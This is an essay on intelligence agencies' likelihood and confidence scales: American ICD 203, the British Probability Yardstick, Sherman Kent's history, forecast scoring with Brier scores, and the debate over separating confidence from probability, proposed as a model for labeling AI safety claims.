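# Intelligence community estimative language and confidence levels as a model for labeling AI safety claims

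## The two scales: how likely a judgment is and how well founded it is

Estimative language is the set of standard terms that intelligence agencies use to state how sure they are of a judgment. American and British analysts work with two scales. One gives the likelihood that a statement is true or that an event will happen, and the other gives the analysts' confidence in the basis for that estimate. A correctly labeled judgment, with invented countries and facts, might read:

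> Northland will likely close its border with Southmark before the end of March. We have low confidence in this assessment, because it rests on one official whose access to the cabinet we cannot confirm.

American analysts define "likely" as a chance of 55 to 80 percent. An official who runs aid convoys across that border can weigh this chance against the cost of a longer route, and at those odds would probably start planning one. The second sentence, about confidence, helps the official decide how firmly to commit. A single new report could move the estimate to 30 percent or to 95, so the official might put off signing a year's contract with a shipping firm and ask how soon the agency can find another source. If the same "likely" had come with high confidence, based on Northland's conduct in dozens of earlier disputes, the official would gain much less by waiting.

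The two ratings can vary separately. An ordinary coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and nobody expects to revise that figure. An analyst who knows nothing about either candidate in a foreign election might also give one of them a 50 percent chance of winning, but would revise that figure after seeing one opinion poll. Scholars dispute whether confidence in this sense is distinct from probability, but the agencies wrote their rules on the assumption that it is.

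An AI safety claim is a published statement about the behavior, capability or risk of an AI system, or about whether a safety method works. For instance, a developer might write that a new model is very unlikely to give a novice real help in making a pathogen. A regulator reading that sentence would want to know the same two things as the convoy official, how large the remaining chance is and what the estimate is based on. The estimate could be based on a year of trials with hundreds of volunteers, or on an afternoon of test prompts by the developer's own staff.

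### The American standard

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for their analysts in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Analysts who state a likelihood must use a term from one of two rows, an approach with roots in the work of Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst in the early Cold War.

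| | 01–05% | 05–20% | 20–45% | 45–55% | 55–80% | 80–95% | 95–99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | almost no chance | very unlikely | unlikely | roughly even chance | likely | very likely | almost certain(ly) |
| Second row | remote | highly improbable | improbable (improbably) | roughly even odds | probable (probably) | highly probable | nearly certain |

The seven bands are symmetric around 50 percent but vary in width, from four points for the outermost bands to twenty-five for "likely". The odds in favor of a "likely" event can be as low as 11 to 9 or as high as 4 to 1. An official who would reroute the convoys only if the chance of closure were above two in three cannot tell from the word alone whether it is. Neighboring bands also share their edges, so a chance of exactly 20 percent is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The table has no term for a chance below 1 percent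 or above 99, which matters a great deal for rare disasters, though little for border closures.

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to stay within one row of probability terms. A reader who sees "likely" in one paragraph and "probable" in the next may well think they mean different things. Analysts who mix the rows must add a disclaimer that the terms express the same probability.

A stricter rule forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We assess with low confidence that Northland will likely close its border" breaks this rule. ODNI's stated purpose is to avoid confusion. A hurried reader of that example could think "low confidence" makes the closure less likely and conclude that the border will probably stay open. The rule applies only to analysts who use a confidence level. The directive requires analysts to explain their confidence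 but does not require the label, so they may instead describe in ordinary prose how good their evidence is.

ODNI also defines the likelihood scale more tightly than the confidence scale. Analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the source material, and on their understanding of the topic. But the directive doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. The term "high confidence" appears in it only once, as an example of a confidence level. Two analysts who agree on a 70 percent chance have to call it "likely" or "probable", but after reading the one official's report on Northland, one could rate their confidence low and the other moderate, and both would be within the rules.

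The labels are one part of what ODNI's nine analytic tradecraft standards require ("tradecraft" is the agencies' word for professional method). Under these standards, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, express and explain uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgments, analyze alternatives, address the customer's needs, argue clearly and logically, explain whether a judgment has changed, make accurate judgments, and use visual material where it helps.

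The standards on sources, uncertainty, assumptions and change provide much of what a reader needs to understand a confidence rating. For sources, analysts should describe whatever affects credibility: how old the information is, whether the source had real access, what motives or biases the source might have, and whether someone could be deceiving the agency. In the Northland case, they would tell the reader that the official heard about the plan secondhand three weeks ago. ODNI also encourages analysts to summarize the whole source base and note which sources matter most to the main judgments.

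Under the standard on uncertainty, which also contains the probability table, analysts should name the causes of their uncertainty, such as gaps in knowledge or old information, and explain how each one affects the analysis. Where appropriate, they should also list indicators, or observable events that would raise or lower the uncertainty. For Northland, one indicator would be an order sending extra guards to the crossing points.

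ODNI defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument. Analysts should state an assumption when the argument depends on it or when it bridges an important gap in the information, and explain what happens to the judgment if it is wrong. Suppose the Northland estimate assumes that the government cares more about stopping migrants than about keeping trade. If that is false, "likely" might have to become "unlikely", so the official with the convoys would want to know that the whole estimate depends on a guess about priorities.

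Analysts should state whether a major judgment is consistent with earlier published analysis, departs from it, or is the first on its topic. ODNI warns them against using boilerplate for this. If an estimate has risen since January, for example, they should explain which new information or reasoning raised it, not just report the rise. They should also report significant disagreements between agencies.

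All of this is still the official standard, as far as the public record shows. ODNI issued the current text of ICD 203 in January 2015 to replace a 2007 version. Later technical amendments concerned annual training and the ombudsman who hears complaints about biased or politicized analysis, not the probability table. The Director of National Intelligence approved the standards again in June 2023. In April 2026 the official list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included ICD 203, under a notice that intelligence policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction". A July copy on an archived site, which ODNI no longer updates, has the same entry and notice. No revised version had been found by early December 2026, though the review could still produce one.

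Some former insiders and commentators want changes to the standards or the probability table. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion piece from May 2026, treats the nine standards as in force and argues that analysts should also convey uncertainty and confidence in dashboards and interactive graphics, where a polished image can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, by a former analyst, proposes replacing the table's seven bands with four, arguing that nobody can forecast human behavior to within five percentage points. That objection overstates the precision the table demands. The edges of the bands fall mostly on multiples of five, but five of the seven bands are at least ten points wide. Using four bands would leave analysts fewer boundaries to argue over,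 but the terms would be less precise for readers.

### The British standard

British analysts also keep likelihood and confidence apart, and they define the second more fully. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the authority behind the British standards, describes both scales in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The scale for likelihood is the Probability Yardstick:

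| Range | Term |
|---|---|
| above 0% to about 5% | remote chance |
| about 10% to about 20% | highly unlikely |
| about 25% to about 35% | unlikely |
| about 40% to below 50% | realistic possibility |
| about 55% to about 75% | likely or probable |
| about 80% to about 90% | highly likely |
| about 95% to below 100% | almost certain |

PHIA prefers words to bare numbers because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent would look more precise than it is. The yardstick is also meant to stop analysts from using phrases like "Y might happen", which sound like judgments but commit them to nothing.

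The British bands have gaps between them, unlike the American ones. No term covers 7 percent, or 22, or 38. This avoids shared edges like the one at 20 percent in the American table, but an analyst whose best estimate is 38 percent has to round it to "unlikely" or "realistic possibility". The word "about" softens most of these gaps. The oddest gap is in the middle, where "realistic possibility" stops short of 50 percent and "likely" starts at about 55, so no British term covers the toss of a fair coin. The British scale also reaches further at the extremes than the American one, so "remote chance" covers a probability of one in a thousand as well as one in twenty.

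The American and British scales often agree. An 85 percent chance is "very likely" on the first and "highly likely" on the second. But at 42 percent, an American analyst must write "unlikely" or "improbable", while a British analyst with the same evidence and the same estimate writes "realistic possibility". An official who reads both reports without the tables could easily think that the allies disagree, because the American term suggests the event probably won't happen and the British term suggests taking it seriously.

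British analysts rate how well founded a judgment is with the Analytical Confidence Rating, which is high, moderate or low. PHIA defines analytical confidence as the "soundness and stability of the foundations" of the likelihood estimate, and adds that it can show how susceptible a judgment is to change. Analysts choose the rating using an evaluation tool with three criteria: the information base (the information and sources behind the assessment), analytical rigour (how carefully the analysts examined that information), and the complexity and volatility of the subject (for example, how quickly the situation is evolving).

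That last criterion can change the confidence rating. Suppose British analysts had three excellent sources in Northland's cabinet, and the country's president changed course every week. Their information would be strong and their analysis might be faultless, yet the estimate could be out of date within days, so the criterion gives them a reason to rate their confidence below high. ICD 203 lists "the nature of the issue" among the causes of uncertainty that analysts should note, but not among the things confidence may rest on, so an American analyst could reasonably express high confidence in the same judgment.

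The British rating comes with a short statement of what causes the remaining uncertainty, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how the analysts could increase their confidence. This statement may be more useful to a decision maker than the rating, because "low" could mean that the agency needs one more source, which it might find in a week, or that the outcome depends on a decision nobody in Northland has yet made. Still, PHIA's public guidance gives no threshold between moderate and high, so British ratings also depend on the judgment of whoever fills in the tool.

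### Checking likelihoods against outcomes

In its Common Analytical Standards, PHIA (2025) asks analysts to write falsifiable judgments, each with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. The Northland judgment meets this standard because anyone can see on April 1 whether the border closed. But readers can learn very little about the analysts from a single outcome. If the analysts use "likely" properly, between a fifth and almost half of the events they call likely will not happen. Judging the analysts requires a long record of their forecasts and a way to grade it.

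Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the forecasts come true. One measures it by grouping forecasts by stated probability and counting how many in each group came true. As van Gelder explains in *Brier score composition* (2015), a perfectly calibrated forecaster's success rate in each group equals the group's stated probability, so 70 percent of the 70 percent forecasts come true. If 90 percent of them come true, the forecaster is underconfident, and if only half do, the forecaster is overconfident.

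The Brier score boils a whole record down to one number. It began in meteorology, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up a subject that had been controversial for more than half a century: how to grade a weather forecast. For events that either happen or do not, the formula is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the analysts had made five forecasts about Northland.

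| Forecast | Stated probability (f) | Outcome (o) | (f − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| The border closes by the end of March | 0.70 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Northland recalls its ambassador by June | 0.70 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Trade talks resume in April | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |
| The ceasefire lasts through April | 0.90 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The finance minister resigns by May | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.69, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.138. Lower scores are better. A perfect record scores 0, and being certain of the wrong outcome every time scores 1. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25, according to the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, so these analysts did better than that. Brier's original version counts the error on both the event and its opposite, which doubles every score and raises the maximum to 2. Scores from two studies can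 be compared directly only if both used the same version.

The ambassador forecast accounts for 0.49 of the 0.69 in the example. Had the analysts put it at 95 percent, its squared gap would have been about 0.90 and their overall score about 0.22, barely better than the shrug. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it also rewards honesty. An analyst who believes the chance is 70 percent and reports it can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Either exaggerating to 90 percent or hedging to 50 worsens the expected score to 0.25.

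One of the two events forecast at 70 percent came true, which is almost no evidence of overconfidence. With two forecasts, the observed rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and Van Gelder warns that luck can dominate in such a tiny set.

Good calibration is also not enough to make a forecaster useful. In a worked example by Kolassa, 64 forecasts earn a Brier score of 0.199, and 30 of the 64 events happen. The score breaks down into three parts:

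Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability, 0.012 in the example, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed rate in each group. Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so a low number is good. Resolution, 0.061, measures how far the observed rates in the groups spread out from the overall rate. A high number is good because it means the forecaster can tell probable events from improbable ones. Uncertainty, 0.249, depends only on how often the events happen overall, so the forecaster cannot change it. Someone who knew that 30 of the 64 events would happen and answered 47 percent every time would be almost perfectly calibrated but would have no resolution. That person would score 0.249, and the forecasts would not help anyone decide about a particular border.

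Scoring a verbal estimate takes an extra step because the formula requires a single number and "likely" covers a range, from 55 to 80 percent. If the border closes, the squared gap is about 0.20 for a forecast of 55 percent and 0.04 for a forecast of 80 percent, a fivefold difference between two forecasts that both count as "likely." An evaluator can use the middle of the range, 67.5 percent, which gives about 0.11, but the analysts may have meant a different number.

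The Brier score does not use the confidence rating, so a "likely" judgment gets the same score for the same outcome whether confidence is low or high. Under PHIA's definition, however, a low-confidence judgment is more susceptible to change, so low-confidence estimates should, on the whole, move further as new information arrives. An evaluator could check this separately, but only with a dated record of how each estimate moved before the outcome was known.

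## The agencies' own record: how the labels developed from 1951

The likelihood scale and the confidence scale developed separately. American analysts began to argue about probability words in 1951, over one phrase in a report on Yugoslavia. Confidence ratings had other origins, and for decades nobody settled what they meant. An official order to state the two separately came only in 2013. Anyone who applies the labels to AI safety claims is borrowing two tools that different people made for different problems and that the agencies struggled to combine.

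### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies issued *Probability of an Invasion of Yugoslavia in 1951*, the twenty-ninth in a new series of formal joint assessments called National Intelligence Estimates. Yugoslavia's communist government had broken with Stalin, and officials in Washington feared an attack by the Soviet Union and its satellite states. The agencies cited military and propaganda preparations in the satellites and concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

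Sherman Kent, a historian from Yale, was deputy head of the CIA office that drafted the text. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, the panel that had agreed on the wording, the same question. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, with the rest scattered in between.

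The Board's answers troubled Kent more than the planners' misreading did. A glossary might have helped the planners, but the Board members had approved a sentence without agreeing on what it meant. One member thought an attack was four times as likely as another did, and both could approve the sentence because its wording was vague. Kent wondered whether the Board had spent five months agreeing on estimates that its members understood differently.

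The attack never came, though a single outcome is a poor guide to which Board member had the best estimate.

### Kent's three statements and his table

Kent and a colleague on the Board, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, set out to give the words fixed meanings. Kent did not publish a full account until 1964, in the CIA's internal journal. It opens with an officer making three statements in a briefing on photographs from a reconnaissance flight.

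The officer first says that there is a new airfield at a certain location, with a runway 10,000 feet long. This is about as close to plain fact as intelligence gets. He then says that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. Somebody knows whether it is, but the officer has to infer it from the military aircraft and protected parking bays, and Kent thought such evidence went about 90 percent of the way to proving it. Finally, the officer says that the country will "probably" lengthen the runways and use the field as a strategic base. He has almost no evidence for this, and there may be no answer yet, because the country's leaders may not have decided.

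The three statements differ in how well founded they are, which a confidence rating now describes. Kent had no separate label for that difference. He expected an officer with weak evidence to choose a weaker likelihood word, such as "probably" instead of "almost certainly", and to use "possible" if he could not give odds at all. Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate, so he banned modifiers such as "serious" and "distinct", which turn the word back into a vague statement of odds. An analyst could therefore mark a judgment as too poorly founded for any odds, but one who thought the chance was 75 percent had no standard way to add that the evidence for that figure was weak.

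Customers made even the plain "possible" hard to use, because analysts who declined to estimate something could expect to hear "what are you paid for anyway?" Kent described how his office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The estimators printed a warning in red across the tables in case somebody separated them from the cautions in the text.

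For judgments that could carry odds, Kent and Foster first listed eleven phrases that seemed to express different degrees of probability and then attached numbers to them. They soon gave this up. Intelligence data did not justify such fine distinctions, and readers would not have noticed them anyway. On the second try they began with the numbers and allowed only five bands between certainty and impossibility:

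| Kent's term | Central figure | Give or take about | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 12% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5% | 2–12% |

The table leaves small gaps at 12 to 20 percent and 60 to 63 percent, though its ranges are qualified by "about", which may account for some of the missing values. It also differs from ICD 203, the scale analysts use today, which labels Kent's central figure for "almost certain", 93 percent, as only "very likely".

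Kent urged readers to consider the reverse of each estimate. If analysts called it unlikely that Castro would try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane in the coming year, they meant there was about a 25 percent chance that he would. (Kent was slightly inconsistent here, because he listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which the table centers on 30 percent.) He admitted that words for low probabilities caused a special problem. A 30 percent chance of something dangerous is serious, but an analyst who calls it "improbable" sounds as if he is dismissing it. Kent's only advice was to use a few more words.

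In a footnote, he also took up sentences with two expressions of uncertainty, such as "we believe it is likely". His colleagues used "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", or about 75 percent. Taken literally, then, the sentence expressed a 75 percent chance of a 75 percent chance:

0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56

This multiplication turns odds of 3 to 1 into odds worse than 3 to 2. Kent thought it ridiculous, because analysts who wrote "we believe" were usually just being modest. He would have ruled that "we believe" did not change the odds given by "likely". The same kind of sentence later caused trouble again, with "high confidence" in place of "we believe".

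### Why Kent's scheme did not prevail

Kent called his own side "mathematicians" and his opponents "poets", which he meant as a criticism. The poets thought that a writer on uncertain human affairs could convey only a general sense of things, and they liked phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible". If an analyst wrote that Khrushchev "may well" have had some plan in the back of his mind, the poets would argue that nobody had the evidence to write "probably", and that cutting "well" would lose a shade of meaning. Kent replied that a writer who added "well" was hinting at the odds without committing to any.

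Kent conceded that there were probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and that they would miss the meaning of a careful term however hard the writer worked on it. "I am not reconciled; I deplore it," he wrote. His only evidence of how readers understood such terms was the Yugoslavia story, which concerned a phrase he had since banned rather than any of his own five terms.

In a note added to a later reprint of the essay, the CIA conceded that Kent's effort "did not prevail". Kent had given up on an agreed vocabulary long before 1964. Foster, his only solid ally, left early. Some colleagues ignored the table and others laughed at it. Kent thought that using only five phrases would make the prose unbearable, so he accepted synonyms, and the list kept growing. He recalled that General Walter Bedell Smith, the director of central intelligence, introduced "we believe" in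 a handwritten revision, and nobody in the drafting office could tell a director that his wording was against the rules.

Others who shared Kent's taste for precision had their own systems. The specialists who interpreted aerial photographs called a building's function "possible" when the evidence made it more likely than the other functions they had considered, so their "possible" meant roughly what Kent meant by "probable". Their "probable" matched his "almost certain". Military attachés graded the content of reports from 1 to 6, with "possibly true" at 3, although Kent didn't want "possible" used to express a degree of likelihood. An official who read all three kinds of document had to interpret the same terms differently in each.

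The lack of an enforceable rule probably hurt Kent's scheme more than the poets' arguments did. According to the CIA historians' introduction to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), a collection of his essays, he chaired the Board from 1952 until 1967. In that time he persuaded some colleagues and wore down others, but his table remained a recommendation, and the directors who approved the estimates could use whatever wording they liked.

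### Percentages and letter grades in 1976

Kent's table caught on best at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon. Arms Control Wonk's *Estimative Language, Then and Now* (2008) describes a chart of such terms in a DIA estimate on Chinese strategic forces from December 1974. By September 1975, DIA was printing a table inside the covers of its estimates. *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (Marchio, 2026), a history, shows a version of this table with rounder numbers than Kent's, putting "near certainty" at 90 to 99 percent and starting "probable" at 60. The table keeps Kent's rule that "possible" on its own means nobody can give the odds.

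Some of DIA's customers wanted numbers in the text. In *If the Weatherman Can* (2014), James Marchio, who led ODNI's rewrite of ICD 203 that year, collected their complaints from declassified files. Andrew Marshall of Henry Kissinger's staff told the agencies in 1973 that their ways of conveying uncertainty were unsatisfactory. A Pentagon official wrote the next year that readers had "an uneasy feeling" about flat conclusions on complex subjects. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, disliked phrases such as "it is believed". Samuel Wilson, who took over DIA in May 1976, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could do better too.

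DIA began a trial in January 1976. In selected reports, analysts gave a percentage for the chance that a judgment was valid and a letter for their confidence in the source material, with A for high, B for medium and C for low. They might have marked the invented judgment about Northland's border "70%, C". These paired labels were close to the modern form almost forty years before ICD 203 separated the two scales, though the letter graded only the sources and a confidence rating now covers more.

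At the end of the trial, DIA surveyed 750 readers of its short intelligence notices, and only 128 (17 percent) replied. Most respondents liked the percentages, which they said increased their confidence in DIA's judgments and gave more credibility to briefings based on them. There was "little enthusiasm" for the letters. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, so the survey is a weak guide to what the other 622 thought. DIA still acted on the results, and in July 1976 it extended the percentages to every major judgment in the notices and dropped the letters.

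So the confidence rating was the first part of the label to fail in use. Marchio does not report why readers were unenthusiastic about it. A bare C may have been too little to act on, since readers could not tell from the letter what was wrong with the sources or whether better ones were coming. The survey did not cover ratings accompanied by an explanation, which analysts must now provide.

The percentages lasted at least until August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio found no document that explains why they ended, but the timing suggests that they had lost their sponsors. Ellsworth left office in January 1977 and Wilson in August. Eugene Tighe, who then took over DIA, had already doubted that expressing uncertainty explicitly "could be done or would be useful". The agencies were also busy with congressional investigations, budget cuts and foreign crises.

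The evidence of demand for numerical probabilities is mixed. A CIA study from April 1977, based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence, found little concern about ordinary words such as "probably", and nobody held up the numerical trials as an example to follow. But in a 1978 White House budget office survey, some Pentagon customers singled out DIA's numbers for praise. Perhaps the percentages appealed to DIA's own readers but to hardly anyone else. Training did not spread the use of percentages far either. By early 1979, 210 people had taken a course on statistical concepts for analysts, 134 of them from DIA. One CIA graduate of the course found no support in his office for using any of it in political analysis.

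Several DIA analysts worried that a percentage would make a hunch look more precise than it was. Donald Mathis, who wrote the notices, instead blamed poor training and DIA's inconsistent tracking of how accurate the judgments turned out to be. His criticism seems more damaging, because analysts who write "70 percent" risk looking falsely precise in exchange for a record that can be scored, and DIA never properly kept that record.

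### Where the word "confidence" came from

Kent's essay uses the word "confidence" a few times in its everyday sense, as when people make casual estimates "with a high order of confidence", but never defines it or gives a scale for it. Official glossaries of intelligence terms from the late 1970s and the 1980s have no entry for it either.

The confidence rating has a more complicated history. One of the earliest cases in Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* is a 1953 paper on Soviet production statistics. It was intended to show how much confidence each figure deserved, in a sense close to a margin of error. In DIA's 1976 trial, confidence meant trust in the source material. In 1984, an interagency committee on weapons and space systems adopted a "Revised Confidence Level Table" whose levels were probabilities. The top level, "very high", meant a likelihood above 90 percent,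 and the phrases for that level ranged from "high probability" to "we know".

Within about thirty years, official documents had used "confidence" for the error around a number, the quality of a source and the probability of an event. A reader could reasonably have read "high confidence" in an estimate in any of these three ways. Analysts in the 1990s mostly stated likelihood in words, although at least four National Intelligence Estimates between 1992 and 1994 gave betting odds or percentages for key judgments. Explicit ratings of high, moderate or low confidence were rare before 2002. Analysts began to use them more often between 2000 and 2002 but did not define the levels.

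### The Iraq estimate and the 2004 law

The most notorious case is the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. In the *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the agencies wrote that Iraq "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade" if left unchecked, using one of Kent's words for likelihood. In the same sentence they wrote that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", with no likelihood word. Elsewhere in the estimate they gave high confidence to the claim about chemical and biological weapons and moderate confidence to the claim that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon. After the 2003 invasion, American search teams looked for stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons and did not find them.

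Nobody had defined "high confidence". Readers could take it to mean that the claim was nearly certain or that the sources were excellent, and the unqualified "has" encouraged them to believe both. Yet the agencies admitted in the opening paragraphs of the key judgments that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programs. A definition alone would not have corrected the analysis, which had deeper problems than its wording. But if analysts had been required to explain the basis for their high confidence, they would have had to put that admission next to the claim, and a skeptical reader might have noticed that the two were hard to reconcile.

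Congress responded to the Iraq estimate and the attacks of September 11, 2001, with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The law required evaluators to check whether intelligence products "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". This gave the reformers the outside authority that Kent had lacked, and a director could no longer treat an analyst's wording as a question of taste. But Congress did not define confidence, and the phrase "uncertainties or confidence" left open whether the two were different things.

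Mark Lowenthal was a senior CIA official responsible for analysis when the agencies wrote the Iraq estimate. He realized afterward that policymakers might not understand terms like "high confidence" or "likely", so he asked a colleague, Robert Walpole, to write an explanation. In 2005, the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, began printing it as a text box titled "What We Mean When We Say".

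The box explained the two things an estimate often conveys, a likelihood and a level of confidence. High confidence generally meant that the judgment rested on high-quality information, or that the nature of the issue made a solid judgment possible. Moderate confidence meant that the information was credible and plausible but lacked the quality or corroboration for a higher rating. Low confidence meant that the information was questionable or fragmentary, or that there were serious concerns about the sources. The box also included a warning that a high-confidence judgment could still be wrong.

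In 2005, the page listed seven likelihood terms in order from "remote" to "almost certainly", without percentages like those Kent had offered in 1964. It used "might" for events whose likelihood analysts could not assess, as Kent had wanted to use "possible". Phrases such as "we cannot rule out" marked unlikely events that were important enough to mention. Lowenthal thought the page was an intellectual success but asked whether policymakers ever read it.

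ODNI issued the first ICD 203 in June 2007. It required analysts to state their level of confidence in a judgment, explain the basis for it, and link gaps and contrary reports to that level. According to a 2019 paper that ODNI released in 2024, the directive did not define confidence levels. Most agencies adopted the council's three levels but disagreed about how to choose among them. These agencies all put source quality first, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. The same evidence could therefore support "high" confidence at one agency and "moderate" at another. ODNI's own staff drafted rules for expressing uncertainty in 2007 and 2008, but they were never approved.

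### The Iran estimate: confidence in the place of likelihood

Later in 2007, the National Intelligence Council produced an estimate on Iran's nuclear program, with the explanatory box on page five. In *Looking at the Fine Print*, Kristan Wheaton, who taught intelligence analysis at Mercyhurst University, compared the box with the judgments that followed it. Wheaton singled out the council's judgment "with high confidence that Iran will not be technically capable" of making enough plutonium for a bomb until about 2015.

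The sentence gives a confidence level but no likelihood. "Will not" expresses certainty about a future that nobody could be certain of, while "we judge" marks the claim as an estimate. A reader who wants the odds has only "high confidence" to go on and will naturally treat it as a probability, although according to the box on page five it describes the information behind the judgment.

An analyst who followed the box could have written, "It is very unlikely that Iran will be able to produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. We have high confidence in this judgment, because..." but would have had to choose between "very unlikely" and "remote". The agencies avoided that choice in the published sentence, much as the Board had avoided a similar one in 1951 by writing "serious possibility".

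Wheaton found the same problem in a statement about the past, that Iranian military entities had been working to develop nuclear weapons until fall 2003. He argued that the agencies should have dropped "we assess" if they knew this, and said how likely it was if they did not. He tried reading "high confidence" as how sure the analysts felt, as another word for likelihood, and as something like the margin of error in an opinion poll, but none of these readings fit both the box and the sentences. He suspected that either he had missed something or the agencies did not know what they meant.

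Wheaton's point matters in practice because a busy official would read "high confidence that Iran will not" as "almost certainly will not", and the agencies had said in print that they did not mean that.

### Separate statements, 2013 to 2015

In June 2013, Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance in response to senior officials' complaints that the reports' statements about confidence were confusing. According to ODNI's 2019 paper, he described analytic confidence as the degree of conviction in a judgment, based mainly on how far analysts trusted their sources. He ordered analysts to state likelihood and confidence separately in the council's products and in material for the President's Daily Brief. Other offices could still decide whether to use confidence levels. He promised that the next version of ICD 203 would make separate statements the standard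 for every agency.

Cardillo's definition made confidence similar again to the letter grades of 1976, which had also measured trust in sources. It was narrower than the definition in the council's text box, which also allowed high confidence based on the nature of the issue. An analyst with poor sources on a simple question could have assigned high confidence to a judgment under the text box, but would have struggled to do so under Cardillo's guidance.

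The new ICD 203, issued in January 2015, included Cardillo's separation. ODNI also added a table that ties probability words to percentages, which Marchio describes as an adaptation of Kent's. After half a century, the mathematicians had their table in an official rule that covered every agency, but ODNI added nothing comparable for the confidence levels.

Marchio reports that in September 2025 ODNI was considering another revision of ICD 203, a major part of which concerned how to express uncertainty. One idea was to use color and shading to show how uncertain each judgment is.

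## Whether confidence can be separated from probability

ODNI's rule against putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence makes sense only if the two measure different things, and some people inside the agencies doubt that they do. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth, and Richard Zeckhauser, an economist at Harvard, offer the fullest defense of the distinction. They developed it in response to a president's complaint that hearing several probabilities for the same fact had left him more confused.

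### The odds that bin Laden was in Abbottabad

In fall 2010, intelligence officials told President Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had reportedly found the compound by following a man they believed had once been bin Laden's courier. In a phone call, the man had said he was "with the same people as before". But the compound could also have belonged to a drug dealer, another terrorist or a wealthy recluse.

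*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) draws on journalists' accounts of a March 2011 meeting at which Obama's advisers gave him very different odds that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. The head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95 percent, while Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put it at 60 percent. Most people at the meeting were near 80 percent, and some were as low as 40 or 30 percent. The lowest figure came from a "Red Team" of analysts told to play devil's advocate.

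Obama said afterward that he had been getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" about whether bin Laden was in the compound. *Principles of Intelligence Analysis* (Levine, 2021) quotes the president's memoir, in which Obama cuts the discussion short by saying "this is a fifty-fifty call". American forces raided the compound in May and found bin Laden there.

The advisers disagreed even though, as Morell told Obama, they were all looking at the same intelligence. The counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after a run of successes, while Morell had become wary of circumstantial evidence after working on the Iraq weapons estimate.

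### Why a range implies a single number

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama could have turned the whole range into one number. They imagine two identical-looking urns, one in which 40 percent of the marbles are red and one in which 80 percent are. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60 percent chance of drawing red, because ½ × 40 + ½ × 80 = 60. A president who finds estimates of 40 and 80 percent equally believable is in the same position, so he should act as if the chance were 60 percent.

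The reason lies in how gambles add up. Suppose a raid gains G if bin Laden is there and costs L if he is not. Averaging the value of the raid over the two estimates gives

½(0.4G − 0.6L) + ½(0.8G − 0.2L) = 0.6G − 0.4L

and a flat estimate of 60 percent gives exactly the same value. The width of the range drops out. If the higher estimate is twice as credible as the lower one, the answer rises to 67 percent, and if estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent all deserve equal weight, it is 69. By that standard, Obama's fifty-fifty leaned too far toward the pessimists.

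Many people dislike this conclusion, as Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961. When offered a prize for drawing a red marble, they will pay extra to draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles instead of one with an unknown mix of the two. They will do the same when the prize is for black. If these choices reflected probabilities, red and black would each have less than a 50 percent chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this "ambiguity aversion" as an error. A president may have good reason to fear a failed raid, but that fear belongs in L, the loss from failure. If he also lowered the odds of success, he would count it twice.

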